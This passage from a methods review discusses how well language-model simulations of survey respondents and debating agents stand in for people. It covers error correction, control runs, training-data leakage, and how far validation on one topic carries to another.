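Correcting every answer by the average error can also hide errors within groups. Suppose half the population are Democrats, whom the model simulates correctly, and half are Republicans, whose simulated answers are 12 points too high. The average error is 6 points, but subtracting 6 from every answer leaves Democrats 6 points too low and Republicans 6 points too high. To estimate the gap between the parties, researchers need a separate correction for each party, each based on about 250 people instead of 500. Hullman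 makes the same point about relationships between variables, which a model can get very wrong even when its overall error is small.

### Simulations without a human counterpart

The correction needs pairs of human and simulated outcomes for the same case. A case is one person in a survey but the whole exchange in a debate, because Carl's final rating depends on what Dana said. Nobody has a record of the real Carl arguing with the real Dana, and individual runs of a simulated platform with 500 agents have no human counterpart.

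Correcting the agents' opening opinions may achieve little. For example, a population might open at 62 instead of the correct 56, on a model whose attractor is at 80. If the average moves a tenth of the remaining distance to the attractor each round, the uncorrected population reaches 73.7 after ten rounds and the corrected one 71.6. The correction has shrunk from 6 points to 2.1, and it does not change the attractor, which caused most of the movement. Hu and colleagues note a similar limit of their benchmark, since matching fixed distributions of answers does not capture how people interact.

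The best alternative is to have groups of people follow the same protocol as the agents. This is expensive, because 100 people in groups of five give only 20 independent outcomes. The protocols are also hard to match. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) criticises researchers for treating a replication with agents as a direct transfer, when it is closer to a translation between different kinds of subject. For instance, an agent can have the full transcript in its prompt before every reply, while a person remembers only some of it and may be getting tired.

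Control runs without interaction make the comparison with human data more informative. Suppose agents' climate ratings rise by 2.0 points after a debate and by 1.6 when each agent reconsiders its answer alone. For people, the increases are 0.4 and 0.1. The total change is five times as large in the simulation, but subtracting the control leaves a debate effect of 0.4 points for agents, close to the 0.3 for people. This subtraction assumes that the effects of reconsidering and debating add up. Without the control runs, a researcher would reject the simulation or, with no human data either, report the full 2.0 points as persuasion.

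Repeating the experiment on several underlying models, as the persona checklist also recommends, can show whether a result depends on one of them. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because many lean left by default and may have been trained on much of the same text.

Finally, the human data should be newer than the model's training data. When Özkan tested a model on a past Turkish election, its stated distribution was even closer to the official result than the survey respondents' own reports of their votes. A simulation that is more accurate than voters' own reports has probably memorized the result. Özkan cites a count by Anthis and colleagues in which only one of 53 studies controlled for such leakage. New data soon stops providing a fair test, since the next model may have trained on the answers and a model with web search can look them up.

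### What simulations are good enough for

Anthis and colleagues concede that results have been limited and that few social scientists have adopted the method, but they argue that it can succeed if researchers overcome five challenges they consider tractable. The work described in this and earlier sections gives this view some support. Fine-tuning on survey answers restored much of the missing variety, and richer personal data reduced every distortion that Park and colleagues measured.

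Sceptics doubt that a model's success on one task will carry over to the next. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that models' answers differed notably from people's when small changes in wording greatly altered a question's meaning. This happened even with CENTAUR, a model fine-tuned on data from psychological experiments. The paper concludes that researchers must validate a model against human responses for every new application. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) goes further, arguing that models can complement human participants but never replace them. One fallacy in the published version is treating agreement between a model and people as an explanation of people's behaviour.

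Researchers disagree about whether a model that passes validation on ten political topics can be trusted on an eleventh. If it can, simulations could save a great deal of money. If every topic needs its own human sample, the only saving comes from the precision gained through the correction, which at a correlation of 0.2 is worth 21 respondents in 500. The evidence so far mostly suggests that validation on one topic is not enough to trust a model on another. In Cummins's data, combinations that ranked people more accurately on one questionnaire tended to do so on the other (r = 0.40), but success in matching the spread of answers did not carry over. The digital twins that did well on questions held back from their own survey were hardly more accurate than demographic personas in new studies.

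*Invasion of the Mind Snatchers* (Verhagen, Wijermans and colleagues, 2025) sets out agent-based modellers' worries about language-model agents and productive ways to use them. Larooij and Törnberg think generative simulations are currently too opaque to explain a mechanism, as Schelling's model of simple households did, and too poorly validated to count as evidence about real societies. They see more promise in using simulations early in theorising, to suggest ideas that other methods then test.

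Ye and colleagues propose matching the checks to the claim a simulation is used to support. A simulation that only suggests a hypothesis needs modest evidence that the result does not depend on one prompt, one run or one model. A claim about why parties separate on social media needs tests of the personas, memory, network and measurements. Advice to a platform or a government needs the strictest checks, because readers may take simulated effects as predictions.

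Even exploratory use carries some risk. A researcher who screens 50 ideas with simulated people and pursues the largest effects may pick the ones the model exaggerates most, and one who plans a sample size from synthetic data may recruit far too few people. Hullman suggests that before a study begins, researchers could have the model generate data under several assumptions, such as a small effect in everyone or a large effect in a few, and check whether their planned analysis would tell these cases apart. This use does not require the model to be right about people.
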